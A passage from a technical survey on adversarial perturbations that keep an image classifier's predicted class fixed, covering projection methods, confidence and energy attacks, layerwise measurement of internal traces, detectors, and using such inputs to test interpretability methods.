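where *Z* is the list of logits, *r* is the perturbation and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term has no gradient at the original image, so it begins to act only after the first step. Krithivasan and colleagues penalised the cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. This protects the class, but it falls as confidence rises, so the search can end with a more confident prediction than it started with.

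Their procedure tunes the strength *c* between searches. If the class has changed at the end of a search, *c* moves halfway towards its maximum and the search restarts. If the class has held, *c* moves halfway towards its minimum. In practice, one round with *c* at 0.5 was enough, and further rounds improved the result by only 2% to 3%. Holding the class barely reduced the effect on activations. For a network trained on MNIST digits, a search with no penalty cut the share of zero activations by a factor of 1.85, but accuracy fell by 70%. With *c* at 0.3, the factor was 1.83 and accuracy did not fall.

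The projection uses *J*, the Jacobian from pixels to logits. If *d* is the step that the search would like to take, the projected step is

$$d_\perp = d - J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} J d.$$

Multiplying this by *J* gives *Jd* − *Jd* = 0, so to first order the logits don't change. It is the closest step to *d* with this property. For example, in a network with three input pixels and two logits, the first logit might be the sum of pixels 1 and 3, and the second might be pixel 2. If the search produces *d* = (3, 2, 1), taking that step would raise the logits by 4 and 2. The formula subtracts (2, 2, 2) and leaves (1, 0, −1), which changes neither logit.

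For a 1,000-class network, *J* takes 1,000 backward passes to compute and fills about 600 megabytes. Holding fewer outputs takes much less computation and memory. If the experimenter only wants to hold the margin, *J* has a single row, and the projection subtracts the part of *d* that lies along the margin's gradient. The formula also requires *JJ*ᵀ to have an inverse, which it never has if the experimenter uses the probabilities of all the classes in place of the logits, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so their changes sum to zero.

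Clipping can undo the projection. If pixel 3 in the example is already black, it cannot go lower, so clipping changes the step to (1, 0, 0) and the first logit rises by 1. Scaling the whole step down preserves the projection, so a Euclidean budget is easier to combine with projection than a per-pixel one. Momentum doesn't undo the projection either, as long as the experimenter projects after adding it.

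Even without clipping, the projected step is exact only within the current linear region, so the experimenter has to recompute *J* after each short step and confirm the result with a forward pass.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) introduced an algorithm of this kind called SiMEC, which repeatedly finds a direction that leaves the output unchanged and takes a small step along it. That paper left convolutional networks and non-smooth activations such as the ReLU to later work. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) applied SiMEC to transformers and suggested a step length of one over the largest singular value of *J*, so that no step would move the output by more than about one unit. SiMEC picks its direction at random from the null space. An experimenter testing an interpretability method would instead want the direction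 in the null space that raises *Q* fastest, which the projection gives.

The perturbation should lie in the null space of the whole path from pixels to logits. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies "harmless" perturbations, which lie in the null space of a single linear layer. If that layer is the first, the perturbation leaves no trace inside the network.

### Changing the confidence

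Galil and El-Yaniv wanted to make a network's confidence useless without changing its accuracy. Their attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones, so it needs the true labels. They measured the damage as the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack raised this average from 7.0% to 55.5% with a budget of 0.005, or 1.3 brightness steps, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Because of the halving, the average step was only 0.0022.

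They also attacked the network without access to its gradients, using ten other ResNet-50s as stand-ins and querying the real network only for its predicted class. With a budget of 0.05, the average error rose to 45.7%. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits them with the first attack on a network's uncertainty estimates.

The later paper *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that an attack on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a citation graph, could push confidence to nearly 1 but often failed to lower it. One reason it gives is that the usual objective lowers the highest probability and raises the second highest. Once two classes reach 50% each, this objective has no gap left to close, even though with 1,000 classes the highest probability could in principle fall to just above 0.1%. An experimenter who wants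 the lowest confidence should therefore minimise the highest probability itself.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) also concludes that overconfidence is easier to produce, this time with images. However, the comparison let the predicted class change, and an ordinary attack makes a network overconfident largely by causing confident mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show which direction is easier when the class must stay the same.

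### Preserving the ranking

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, tried to keep the order of the other classes when moving a chosen target class to the top. They trained a second network that takes an image and returns an altered version, instead of searching separately for each image. After training, making a new example takes very little computation. The training loss is *β* times the squared distance between the two images, plus the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities for the altered image and a desired list of probabilities. To build the desired list, they copied the original probabilities, set the target class to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescaled everything to sum to 1. If the classifier originally ranked the digits 3, 8, 5, 0 and so on, the network for target 7 was trained to produce the ranking 7, 3, 8, 5, 0 and so on.

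This design changes the top class on purpose and tries to preserve the order of the rest, so its outputs are not class-preserving perturbations. On MNIST, with the middle of three settings for *β*, one version made the classifier predict the target class for 82.5% of images, and the original class came second in 96.6% of those. The top five other classes still shifted by 0.83 places on average, so the full order often changed even with only ten classes. For a large ImageNet classifier, Baluja and Fischer report only how often the target class came first, which was between 56.6% and 92.1% of the time for the versions that redrew the whole image.

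A class-preserving version would need another term in the loss that rewards a change inside the network. If the loss had no target class and only rewarded keeping the original ranking, the unaltered image would already satisfy it perfectly.

### Raising the number of active units

In the four networks that Krithivasan and colleagues tested, between 48% and 74% of activations were zero for ordinary images. Perturbations within the budget reduced this share by a factor of 1.25 on average. In a network with 60% zeros, that would raise the share of active units from 40% to 52%. Without a budget, the average factor was 1.70.

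The internal effect carried over to other networks much better than the predicted class did. The researchers made perturbed images for one CIFAR-10 network and ran them through three others. The reduction in zeros was only 10% to 12% smaller than when they attacked those networks directly, but accuracy fell by nearly 60%. For networks whose gradients they could not use, they therefore added a second stage, an ordinary targeted attack that pushed each misclassified image back to its original class. This changed the number of zeros by no more than 2%. Restoring the class afterwards is a workable alternative to holding it fixed throughout, as long as the combined change stays within the budget.

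Inputs that raise a network's energy use are called sponge examples, a term Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simple images based on uniform surfaces worked about as well as those made with the original methods and took a fraction of the time to make. Such an image has no original to compare it with, so it cannot serve as a class-preserving perturbation.

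The most recent successor concerns spiking networks, whose energy use depends directly on how many pulses they send. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) searched for a separate perturbation for each input and raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 on three datasets, while at least 98% of inputs kept their class. A single fixed pattern applied to every input raised it by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. They report a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that kept their class, which is a useful practice to copy. If 98 of 100 images keep their class, their method gives an interval of 93.0% to 99.4%.

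### Following a surface of constant confidence

The images to which a network gives the same confidence for a class form a surface, and the gradient of the confidence is at right angles to it. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* uses this to gradually change one photograph towards another while keeping the first one's predicted class. At each step, the algorithm takes the difference between the target photograph and the current image, removes the part along the gradient, and moves the image by a fraction of what remains. Because the surface curves, the algorithm then adds a small correction to raise the confidence again. It stops if the confidence has dropped too far below its starting value.

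With a ResNet-50, the walk could start from a photograph of a goose and end at an image that looked like a Scottish terrier but that the network still classified as a goose with very high confidence. Across about 1,000 starting photographs with five targets each, the final images had a root-mean-square difference from their targets of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two brightness steps. Confidence averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image, compared with 0.99 at the start.

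The total change in these experiments is roughly the difference between two unrelated photographs, which far exceeds any small budget. An experimenter can still use the individual step for small changes by replacing the direction towards the target photograph with the gradient of *Q* and clipping the total as usual. This is the single-row form of the projection, which needs little computation, with a correction added.

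In the experiments, shrinking one of these changes kept the confidence high, which suggests that halving a rejected step is a sensible strategy. Extending the change even slightly beyond its end made the confidence drop quickly. When the researchers mixed the starting photograph with two different final images, the average confidence over all the mixtures was only 0.56. The average of two perturbations that each hold the class may not hold it, so it needs its own check.

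### Common mistakes

Saving a perturbed image to an 8-bit file can erase the perturbation, because the file stores only whole brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the original pixel values are whole steps, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. Two of the three budgets that Galil and El-Yaniv used when they had full access to the network, 0.00005 and 0.0005, are that small. The VGG16 budget in the activation-count experiments averages about half a step, so rounding would probably remove many of those changes too.

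Rounding can also make a change larger. A change of 0.0025 becomes 0.0039, an increase of more than half. In the margin example, a change of 1.6 brightness steps leaves a margin of 0.6, but rounding it to 2 leaves no margin. The experimenter should therefore check the class on the rounded image, unless the image stays in floating-point form throughout. Rounding weakens large perturbations much less. With no limit on the change, reducing the input to 4 bits weakened the effect on one of Krithivasan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by only 5% to 6%.

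Preprocessing causes similar trouble. Most classifiers resize and crop an image, subtract a mean from each colour and divide by a standard deviation. A perturbation added after these operations may not survive if someone saves the image and passes it through them again. Normalising also changes the units. The usual standard deviations for ImageNet are about 0.225, so a budget of 8/255 applied after the division allows a change of only about 1.8 brightness steps in the picture. In *Butterfly Effect*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017) trained small perturbations to correct wrong predictions. They used ordinary pixel values for one dataset and normalised values for another, so perturbations of the same numerical size in the two experiments are different sizes in the images.

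Finally, the class may hold on one run and change on the next. Dropout randomly switches off units, so the result varies between runs if it stays on. Batch normalisation in training mode makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images processed with it. Yoo and colleagues put their classifiers into evaluation mode, which removes both effects. When Galil and El-Yaniv left dropout on and averaged ten runs, one network's accuracy on 50,000 images rose from 71.58% to 71.72% under the smallest budget, a net difference of about 70 images. Without dropout, the same network's accuracy did not change. If a network has to stay random, the experimenter should repeat the check many times and report how often the class held.

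## Measuring the trace layer by layer

A perturbation's trace in AlexNet's hidden layers consists of about 658,000 activation changes, so researchers summarise each layer with one or two numbers. Depending on which summary they choose, the same trace can seem to grow steadily, jump at the last layer or fade away.

### What to record

The simplest measure is the Euclidean length of the change in a layer's activations. A layer with more units gives a longer change even if each unit changes by the same amount, so the length needs a correction for size. Dividing by the square root of the number of units gives the root-mean-square change, which is the typical change of one unit. Some researchers divide by the number of units instead, which overcorrects. If every unit changes by 0.1, this gives 0.0002 in a layer of 262,144 units and 0.007 in a layer of 200 units, which is 36 times as large only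 because the layer is smaller.

The change per unit also depends on the size of the original activations. Relative change, the length of the change divided by the length of the original activations, removes that dependence. However, an offset shared by all units lowers the relative change, because it cancels in the difference but stays in the denominator. If two activations go from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the relative change is 45%. With an offset of 10, they go from (11, 12) to (11, 13), and the relative change is 6%. In a channel whose activations are close to zero, the denominator is also close to zero, so the relative change can be very large.

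Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. It ignores length, so doubling every activation gives a distance of zero. It also makes small changes look tiny, because it grows roughly with the square of the relative change. A change at right angles to the original activations gives a distance of 0.005 if it is 10% as long as they are, and 0.019 if it is 20% as long.

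Cosine distance can greatly understate a change in the logits. In the earlier four-class example, the logits go from (9, 6, 5, 1) to (6.2, 6, 2, 4) and confidence falls from 94% to 51%, but the cosine distance is only 0.09. Adding 100 to every logit in both vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the distance to 0.0003. Subtracting each vector's mean logit before computing the distance avoids this problem.

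The share of ReLUs that switch on or off shows whether the perturbed image has left the original image's linear region. It counts a unit whose input goes from −0.001 to 0.001 but not one whose input goes from 1 to 6. The experimenter should count units that switch on separately from units that switch off. Krithivasan and colleagues, who raised the number of active units, counted zeros, but that count stays the same if 5% of units switch on and another 5% switch off.

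Amplification is a ratio, so it can be large even when the changes before and after a layer are both small. Growth from 0.0001 to 0.01 is an amplification of 100, though possibly neither change affects the prediction. The table gives invented measurements of one perturbation at four points in an 18-layer ResNet.

| Point in the network | Units | Root-mean-square change | Relative change | Euclidean length | Length divided by units |
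|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | 200,704 | 0.01 | 2% | 4.5 | 0.00002 |
| End of last stage | 25,088 | 0.04 | 8% | 6.3 | 0.00025 |
| After global average pooling | 512 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.0009 |
| Logits | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2% | 1.6 | 0.0016 |

In the last column, the perturbation grows at every point and ends about 70 times larger than it began. The relative change peaks in the last stage and then returns to 2%. The Euclidean length is smaller at the logits than at the end of the first stage.

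The measured change also depends on whether the experimenter records before or after the ReLU. If a unit's input to the ReLU goes from −3 to −0.1, its output stays at zero, though a slightly larger perturbation would make the output positive. Recording before the ReLU shows a change of 2.9 that no later layer receives. In a residual network, recording after the addition makes sense because the branch output alone leaves out the change carried by the skip connection.

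### Five networks in 2019

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) trained VGG-19, ResNet V2-50, Inception-ResNet V2, DenseNet-201 and SENet-154 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each network learned to classify more than 99% of the training images correctly. They then sampled 1,000 of those images and compared them with attacked versions at 7 to 14 points in each network. They used five sets of attacks with different methods and strengths, all based on the gradients of a separate network, a ResNet-18.

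Their Euclidean distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final layer, which computes the logits. The jump was largest in VGG-19. Cosine distance, by contrast, rose through the convolutional layers of three networks and fluctuated in Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201. At the logits it fell to almost nothing in every network except ResNet V2-50. The paper's results section includes ResNet V2-50 among the networks whose Euclidean distance jumped, but its conclusion describes that network as an exception.

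Four of the five attack sets used plain gradient steps and one used momentum. The momentum attack changed the images by a root-mean-square of about 1.2 brightness steps, and the networks still classified 93.1% to 94.6% of them correctly. They had classified at least 99.2% of the original images correctly, so at least 92% of the momentum images must have kept their predicted class in each network. The momentum curve is therefore the most useful of the five for studying class-preserving perturbations. Yoon and colleagues describe the jump at the logits as general, and as larger for the stronger attacks, so it does not seem to require a change of class.

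The curve is an average, though, and a few images that did change class could account for much of it. If 6% of the images changed class and moved ten times as far as the rest, they would contribute 39% of the mean. To measure only the images that kept their class, an experimenter has to drop the others before averaging.

Part of the jump is probably an artefact of the measure, which Yoon and colleagues describe as the Euclidean distance divided by the number of elements in the feature map. If they computed it exactly that way, it has the overcorrection described above and would make 200 logits appear to move much more than a large convolutional layer. This cannot be the only cause, because ResNet V2-50 has the same number of logits but a relatively small distance at the logits.

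The missing ReLU after the last layer also affects the size of the jump. In DenseNet-201, replacing the final pooling and fully connected layer with a single convolution made little difference. The researchers then added a ReLU after the logits, but the network would not train properly, so they used a variant that keeps a quarter of each negative value. The Euclidean distance fell and the cosine distance rose, while accuracy on the momentum set went from 94.3% to 94.0%. The size of the jump therefore depends on what follows the last weighted sum, and it indicates little about how well the network resists the perturbation.

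### A comparison with harmless changes

Without a control, a large jump is hard to interpret, because cropping or flipping the image might cause one too. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, which they revised in 2026, supplied such a control. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 12 combinations. They divided each network into seven or eight transitions between stages. For layer *k* with $D_k$ units and activations $z_k$, they computed

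$$d_k=\frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k+0.0001},$$

where *x* is the original image and *x′* the changed one. Apart from the small constant, $A_k$ is the square of the amplification multiplied by $D_k/D_{k+1}$. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the last hidden layer has 512 values and there are ten logits, so an amplification of exactly 1 between them gives an $A_k$ of 51.

The constant prevents division by zero, but it also reduces the measured growth when the perturbation is very small. If every pixel changes by one brightness step, $d_0$ is about 0.000015 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the constant makes the first $A_k$ 7.5 times smaller.

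Yun and colleagues call random crops, horizontal flips and random noise benign changes. For each transition, they set a bound at the mean plus three standard deviations of $A_k$ under these changes. Averaged over the 12 combinations, at least one transition exceeded its bound for 3.6% of benign changes and 87.5% of attacks. The lowest average for attacks was 81.6%, in VGG-13 on ImageNet.

The 87.5% figure includes failed attacks as far as the paper's description goes, since the researchers computed it over all generated samples and mention no filter for success. It therefore mixes images that changed class with images that did not. A rough estimate of the mixture comes from a ResNet-110 that they attacked on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 8/255:

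| Attack | Images still correct after the attack (ResNet-110) | Images that exceeded a bound (average of 12 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step along the sign of the gradient | 25.8% | 93.9% |
| PGD, many small steps with clipping | 0% | 99.9% |
| CW, an attack on the margin | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks | 0% | 79.8% |

If the 12 combinations resisted the attacks about as well as the ResNet-110 did, at least about three-quarters of the class-preserving FGSM images exceeded a bound. This is because only 6.1% of all FGSM images stayed within every bound, and the estimate counts all of those as having kept their class. By the same reasoning, at least about half of the class-preserving CW images exceeded a bound. Both estimates depend on applying the ResNet-110's accuracies to the 12 combinations, but they suggest that unusual amplification is common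 when an attack fails.

A weakness of the benign bound is that crops and flips change most pixels by a large amount. The change is already large in the first layer, so it has limited room to grow, and $A_k$ stays low for reasons unrelated to harmlessness. Matched noise is a fairer comparison. Yun and colleagues come closest to it when they test a score that combines the largest $A_k$ with a measure of output instability. When they set the threshold so that 5% of noisy images exceeded it, the score still flagged 79.8% of attacks. With all three benign changes in the calibration set, it flagged 88.4%. The threshold based on noise also flagged 65.6% of crops, so what counts as unusual depends heavily on which harmless changes the experimenter includes.

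On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70.2% of the sum of all $A_k$ values, ranging from 51% to 90% across the combinations. If all transitions were equal, each one's share would be 14% with seven transitions or 13% with eight. The researchers report this 70.2% figure only for attacks, so it does not show that attacks are more concentrated than crops or noise.

The location of the largest $A_k$ also varied. It was most often the step to the logits in all four CIFAR-10 networks, and the last convolutional stage in all four CIFAR-100 networks and the ImageNet ResNets. In the ImageNet VGGs it was the first stage. Layer size may explain some of this variation. Going from 512 values to the logits multiplies $A_k$ by 51 for CIFAR-10, which has ten logits, but by only 5 for CIFAR-100, which has 100.

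### Gradual growth or a sudden jump

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues write that the disturbance grows gradually as an attacked image passes through the network. They take this claim from previous papers, and their own evidence is pictures of activations from one block in the middle of a ResNet-50. Strong activations lie mostly on the object in an ordinary photograph, but also appear across the background in the attacked version. In one example, the network classified a digital clock as a space heater after each pixel was changed by at most 16 brightness steps.

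Pictures from a single block can't show how fast a disturbance grows. Xie and colleagues found the disturbance easy to see but hard to quantify, and hard to compare between networks, because adding a layer to remove it changes the size of all the activations. They have indirect evidence that it contributes to errors. Adding four noise-removing blocks to a ResNet-152 raised its accuracy under attack from 52.5% to 55.7%.

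The two accounts can both be right, because they rest on different measurements. One difference is how far apart the recording points are. The last convolutional stage of a ResNet-34 has six convolutional layers. If the change per unit grew by a steady 30% at each of them, it would be 4.8 times as large after the stage, and $A_k$ would be 23. An experimenter who records only at the ends of stages would see this steady growth as one large step.

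Measurements also differ in whether they report absolute growth or ratios. If a change doubles at each of eight steps, it grows from 1 to 256. On a linear plot, the last step looks like a sudden jump because it accounts for about half the rise, but the ratio is 2 at every step. Conversely, a change that grows from 0.001 to 0.1 in the first stage has increased by a factor of 100, but the increase is barely visible on a plot with much larger values. The jump that Yoon and colleagues found at the logits is in absolute size, while the large shifts that Yun and colleagues found are ratios.

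The same activations can also give different results depending on how the units within a layer are combined. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, changed a single pixel in CIFAR images and mapped the resulting differences in each layer of a ResNet. When they averaged the differences over channels, the size stayed about the same from layer to layer. When they took the largest difference at each position, the size rose and fell in waves, and the affected area spread in deeper layers from a point to more than a quarter of the map.

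The claim that "the perturbation grows through the network" means little on its own. A useful report also gives the root-mean-square change and the relative change at every recorded layer, for both the perturbation and matched noise.

### Whether a changed class leaves a larger trace

Vargas and Su offer the most direct comparison of successful and failed attacks in a convolutional network. Of 1,000 attacks on correctly classified images, 318 changed the predicted class. The average difference in each layer was nearly the same for both groups, but the failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image and to be spread more evenly.

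Individual examples show how weak the link is. The trace of one failed attack, on a picture of a cat, had almost disappeared by the last layer. Another, on a horse, spread at least as strongly as a successful attack and lowered confidence from 99% to 52%. A third, on an aeroplane, spread in much the same way but lowered confidence only from 100% to 99%. The aeroplane example matters most because neither the class nor the confidence revealed the change inside the network.

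The printed formulas for these maps subtract the perturbed activations from the original ones without taking absolute values. If someone reused them as written, taking the largest difference would miss every activation that rose, and averaging would let rises and falls cancel. The abstract refers to absolute differences, so the actual calculation may have been correct.

A more recent paper, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), found a difference between image changes that alter a model's answer and those that don't, but it studied models that take a picture and a question and return a text answer, not classifiers. The researchers used everyday alterations such as shifting the picture by a few pixels, rotating it by 30 degrees or laying text over it. On one benchmark, between 4% and 9% of these alterations changed the answer, depending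 on the model. For hundreds of questions, the researchers paired an alteration that changed the answer with one that did not, and measured the Euclidean change at every layer.

At every layer, the average change was at least as large when the answer changed as when it stayed the same. For altered pictures, the gap narrowed in the last layers, where one would expect it to be widest. For reworded questions, it narrowed and then widened again. One possible reason for the gap is that the alterations that changed answers were stronger, since a rotation disturbs far more pixels than a small shift. Differences in strength are less of a problem for Vargas and Su, because all their perturbations changed one pixel.

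Averages over a whole layer may fail to separate the groups because some channels matter more than others. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the effect of individual channels in the 16-channel first layer of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced some of a clean image's channels with those of its attacked version and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. Replacing three particular channels lowered accuracy by 98%. Most of the other 559 sets of three had only a marginal effect.

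The same channels were the most harmful under three quite different attacks, and their filters tended to have the largest weights. The mixtures may contain combinations of activations that no real image would produce, so the experiment shows what the channels can do rather than what they usually do. Still, two perturbations with the same root-mean-square change in that layer could have opposite effects on the class. Recording each channel separately makes a layerwise measurement more informative, and replacing channels one set at a time shows which part of the trace affects the logits.

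### Networks trained on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) asked how this training changes the internal trace. They adversarially trained 45 networks, using three random starts for each combination of three attack types and five attack budgets, and trained three more on ordinary images. All were small fully connected networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units that classified handwritten digits, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

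Their main measure was how far the perturbation moved an image's activations in the last hidden layer, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. They also checked how often the clean version of a perturbed image was still among its ten nearest clean neighbours. No adversarially trained network showed a larger average movement than the ordinary network under any combination of training attack, test attack and budget. Adversarial training therefore reduced the trace, at least in these networks.

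The reduction in movement did not match the usual accuracy scores. One group of networks lost the least accuracy under the attack used in its own training, so it was the most robust by the standard test. Yet its activations moved the most of the three groups at the three largest budgets. At the largest budget, they moved 0.233 of the typical distance on average, and only 30% of perturbed images still had their clean version among the ten nearest neighbours.

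Much of this disagreement comes from the attacks. The attack used to train that group divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. At the same nominal budget, an ordinary network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the weaker attack and 23.2 under FGSM. The group had therefore passed an easier test. When all the networks faced FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and movement agreed on the order:

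| Network | Accuracy lost under FGSM (percentage points) | Movement of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary images | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Trained on the weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Trained on FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The network trained on the weaker attack gained little accuracy, but its activations changed considerably less than the ordinary network's. A smaller trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted class is much harder to change.

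Ismalej and colleagues measured distance after compressing the activations to three dimensions with a method that links each perturbed image to its clean version. The links may pull the pairs together, so the distances are not directly comparable with those measured on raw activations. The researchers also did not separate images that kept their predicted class from those whose predicted class changed.

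### When there is no clean copy

All the measurements so far need the original image. Someone inspecting a network in use has only the image that arrived, and must decide from its activations whether anyone has altered it. The usual approach is to learn the patterns in the activations of ordinary images and flag images whose activations deviate from them.

Yun and colleagues built two tests of this kind. Their recovery test uses small extra networks, trained on ordinary images, that take the activations of the last hidden layer and try to reconstruct those of each earlier layer. If a perturbation changes an early layer in a way that the last hidden layer does not reflect, the reconstruction of the early layer will be wrong. With $e_k$ as the squared reconstruction error at layer *k* and *n* as the number of reconstructed layers, the score is

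$$\text{RT}=\big(\log n-H\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big),$$

where *H* is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and largest when one layer has almost all the error.

With three layers, errors of 1, 1 and 6 give a score of about 1.0, while equal errors, whether all 1 or all 6, give a score of zero. The score therefore suits perturbations that disturb a few layers much more than the others. When the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and a more concentrated error lowers the score. A very low score can then be as suspicious as a very high one.

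The logit test applies up to six slight transformations to the image. The researchers trained these transformations to change the network's hidden-layer activations on ordinary images while keeping its output stable. For each transformation, the test divides the change in the output by the change in the hidden layers, and it gives more weight to images about which the network is uncertain. The combined score converts both results to a common scale based on ordinary images, squares them and adds them. Because of the squaring, unusually low values raise the score just as unusually high ones do.

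To set the threshold, the researchers score a separate group of ordinary images and choose a false alarm rate. With 999 images and a rate of 5%, they flag any new image that scores above the 950th lowest score. This works only if later images resemble those used to set the threshold. With a 5% threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged 5.2% of brightened images, 35% of images with Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on similarly altered images brought all three rates to about 5%.

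A common measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combined score reached an AUC of 99.9% for FGSM and 96.0% for Square, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. The extra networks had about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier. Like other detectors, this one becomes much weaker when an attacker optimises against both the detector and the classifier.

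An older method is deep k-nearest neighbours, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced in 2018. At each layer, it finds the training images whose activations are most similar to the input's and checks whether their labels agree with the prediction. In Yun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 51% and 62%, depending on the attack. It did better on ImageNet, with 89% for FGSM and 78% for PGD.

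Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed another detector in 2018, based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image's activations. If the neighbours lie on a surface of dimension *m*, doubling the distance multiplies their number by about 2*ᵐ*. The idea is that a perturbation pushes the activations off the surface where ordinary images lie, which raises the estimate. The detector needs attacked images for training, and its results depend strongly on which ones are used. On ImageNet, its AUC for PGD was 98% when the training included PGD and 53% when it did not.

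The neighbour method seems poorly suited to perturbations that preserve the predicted class. It relies on disagreement between the prediction and the labels of the nearest images, and a perturbation can change many activations while those labels still match the prediction. The dimensionality estimate uses distances instead of labels, so it does not have this limitation. Yun and colleagues do not score either method separately on images that kept their predicted class.

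The researchers tested their own detector only with random noise, which they added to CIFAR-10 images, keeping those whose predicted class did not change. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flagged 4.5% of these images when the noise was at most 8/255 and 17.5% when it was at most 32/255.

For designed perturbations, the share of correctly classified images that the detector flagged can be calculated from the paper's other figures. With the same threshold and the 8/255 budget, the detector flagged 84.8% of all FGSM images. The classifier alone was right on 25.8% of them, and 90.8% were classified correctly, flagged, or both. Images that were flagged and misclassified therefore make up 65.1% of the total, leaving 19.8% that were flagged but classified correctly. That is 77% of the correctly classified images. The same calculation gives 88% for CW. A second set of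 FGSM figures in the paper gives 82%, so the values vary between runs, but all are far above the 4.5% for random noise of the same maximum size.

These were images whose class an attack had failed to change. Such attacks usually still lower the network's confidence, which the logit test partly relies on. Removing the test's uncertainty term lowered its AUC from 98.6% to 59.4% for PGD but did not change it for FGSM. Holding all the logits fixed would keep that term constant.

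The recovery test does not use the logits, and by itself it reached an AUC of 99.9% for FGSM with a larger budget of 0.05. This AUC is an average over all the attacked images, so if the test included failed attacks and a quarter of the images kept their class, the AUC for those images alone must have been at least 99.7%. Perturbations that keep every logit fixed would be a harder test, but Yun and colleagues did not try them.

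## Setting up a fair test of an interpretability method

To test an interpretability method with a class-preserving perturbation, an experimenter runs the method on the original image and the perturbed one, then compares the change in the method's output with the change in the network's activations. The output might be an attribution map, a list of active features or a sentence about what the network has detected. A good method's output should change when the network's computation changes and stay much the same when it doesn't. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a change in the computation.

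### The case for these inputs

If a test keeps the predicted class fixed, a method can't pass just by tracking that class. For example, a fake method could store one heatmap per class and show the one for the predicted class. It never uses a hidden layer, but its map changes when the prediction changes from "goose" to "terrier", so a test based on class changes would count it as sensitive to the network. If the hidden layers change while the class stays the same, the fake fails because its map doesn't change. A better fake could brighten its map as confidence rises, so the test is stronger if the logits stay fixed too.

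Some standard evaluations have a related weakness. An insertion score, for example, measures how quickly the class score rises as an experimenter reveals pixels in a map's order of importance. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports that optimising directly for this score can reach leading values through internal computations that the original image does not support, a problem that cannot be seen in the output.

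With these inputs, an experimenter can also check a method's output against activation changes that can be computed exactly, whereas nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph. The inputs can be perturbed by different amounts to test whether the method's output changes gradually with the activations, changes only above some threshold or doesn't change at all.

### The network may have changed

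If a small change to an image alters the attribution map but not the predicted class, the network may have reached the same class in a different way, in which case an accurate map ought to change. Researchers first used such images to argue that the attribution method was unreliable. Ju, Zhang and colleagues call this argument a logic trap in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021). They point out that even a two-class model that reasoned at random would keep its answer half the time.

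Their experiment used a text classifier in two parts. The first part selects some of the words in a sentence, and the second part receives only those words, so the selection shows which evidence was available to the classifier. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the first part selected 20% of the words and the classifier was right 85.6% of the time. The researchers then replaced words with synonyms, searching for rewrites that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a rewrite whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20%, 50.5% did. A map that stayed the same after such a rewrite would have been wrong, because the second part had received different words.

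The percentages show that the objection describes a real problem, but they don't apply to image classifiers, because this model was built to make its evidence visible and the search was for the worst case.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing methods on adversarially trained models and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps should make hidden changes inside the network less likely, but neither measures them. An experimenter can measure these changes directly by recording the activations, and also needs some large ones to test whether the method detects them.

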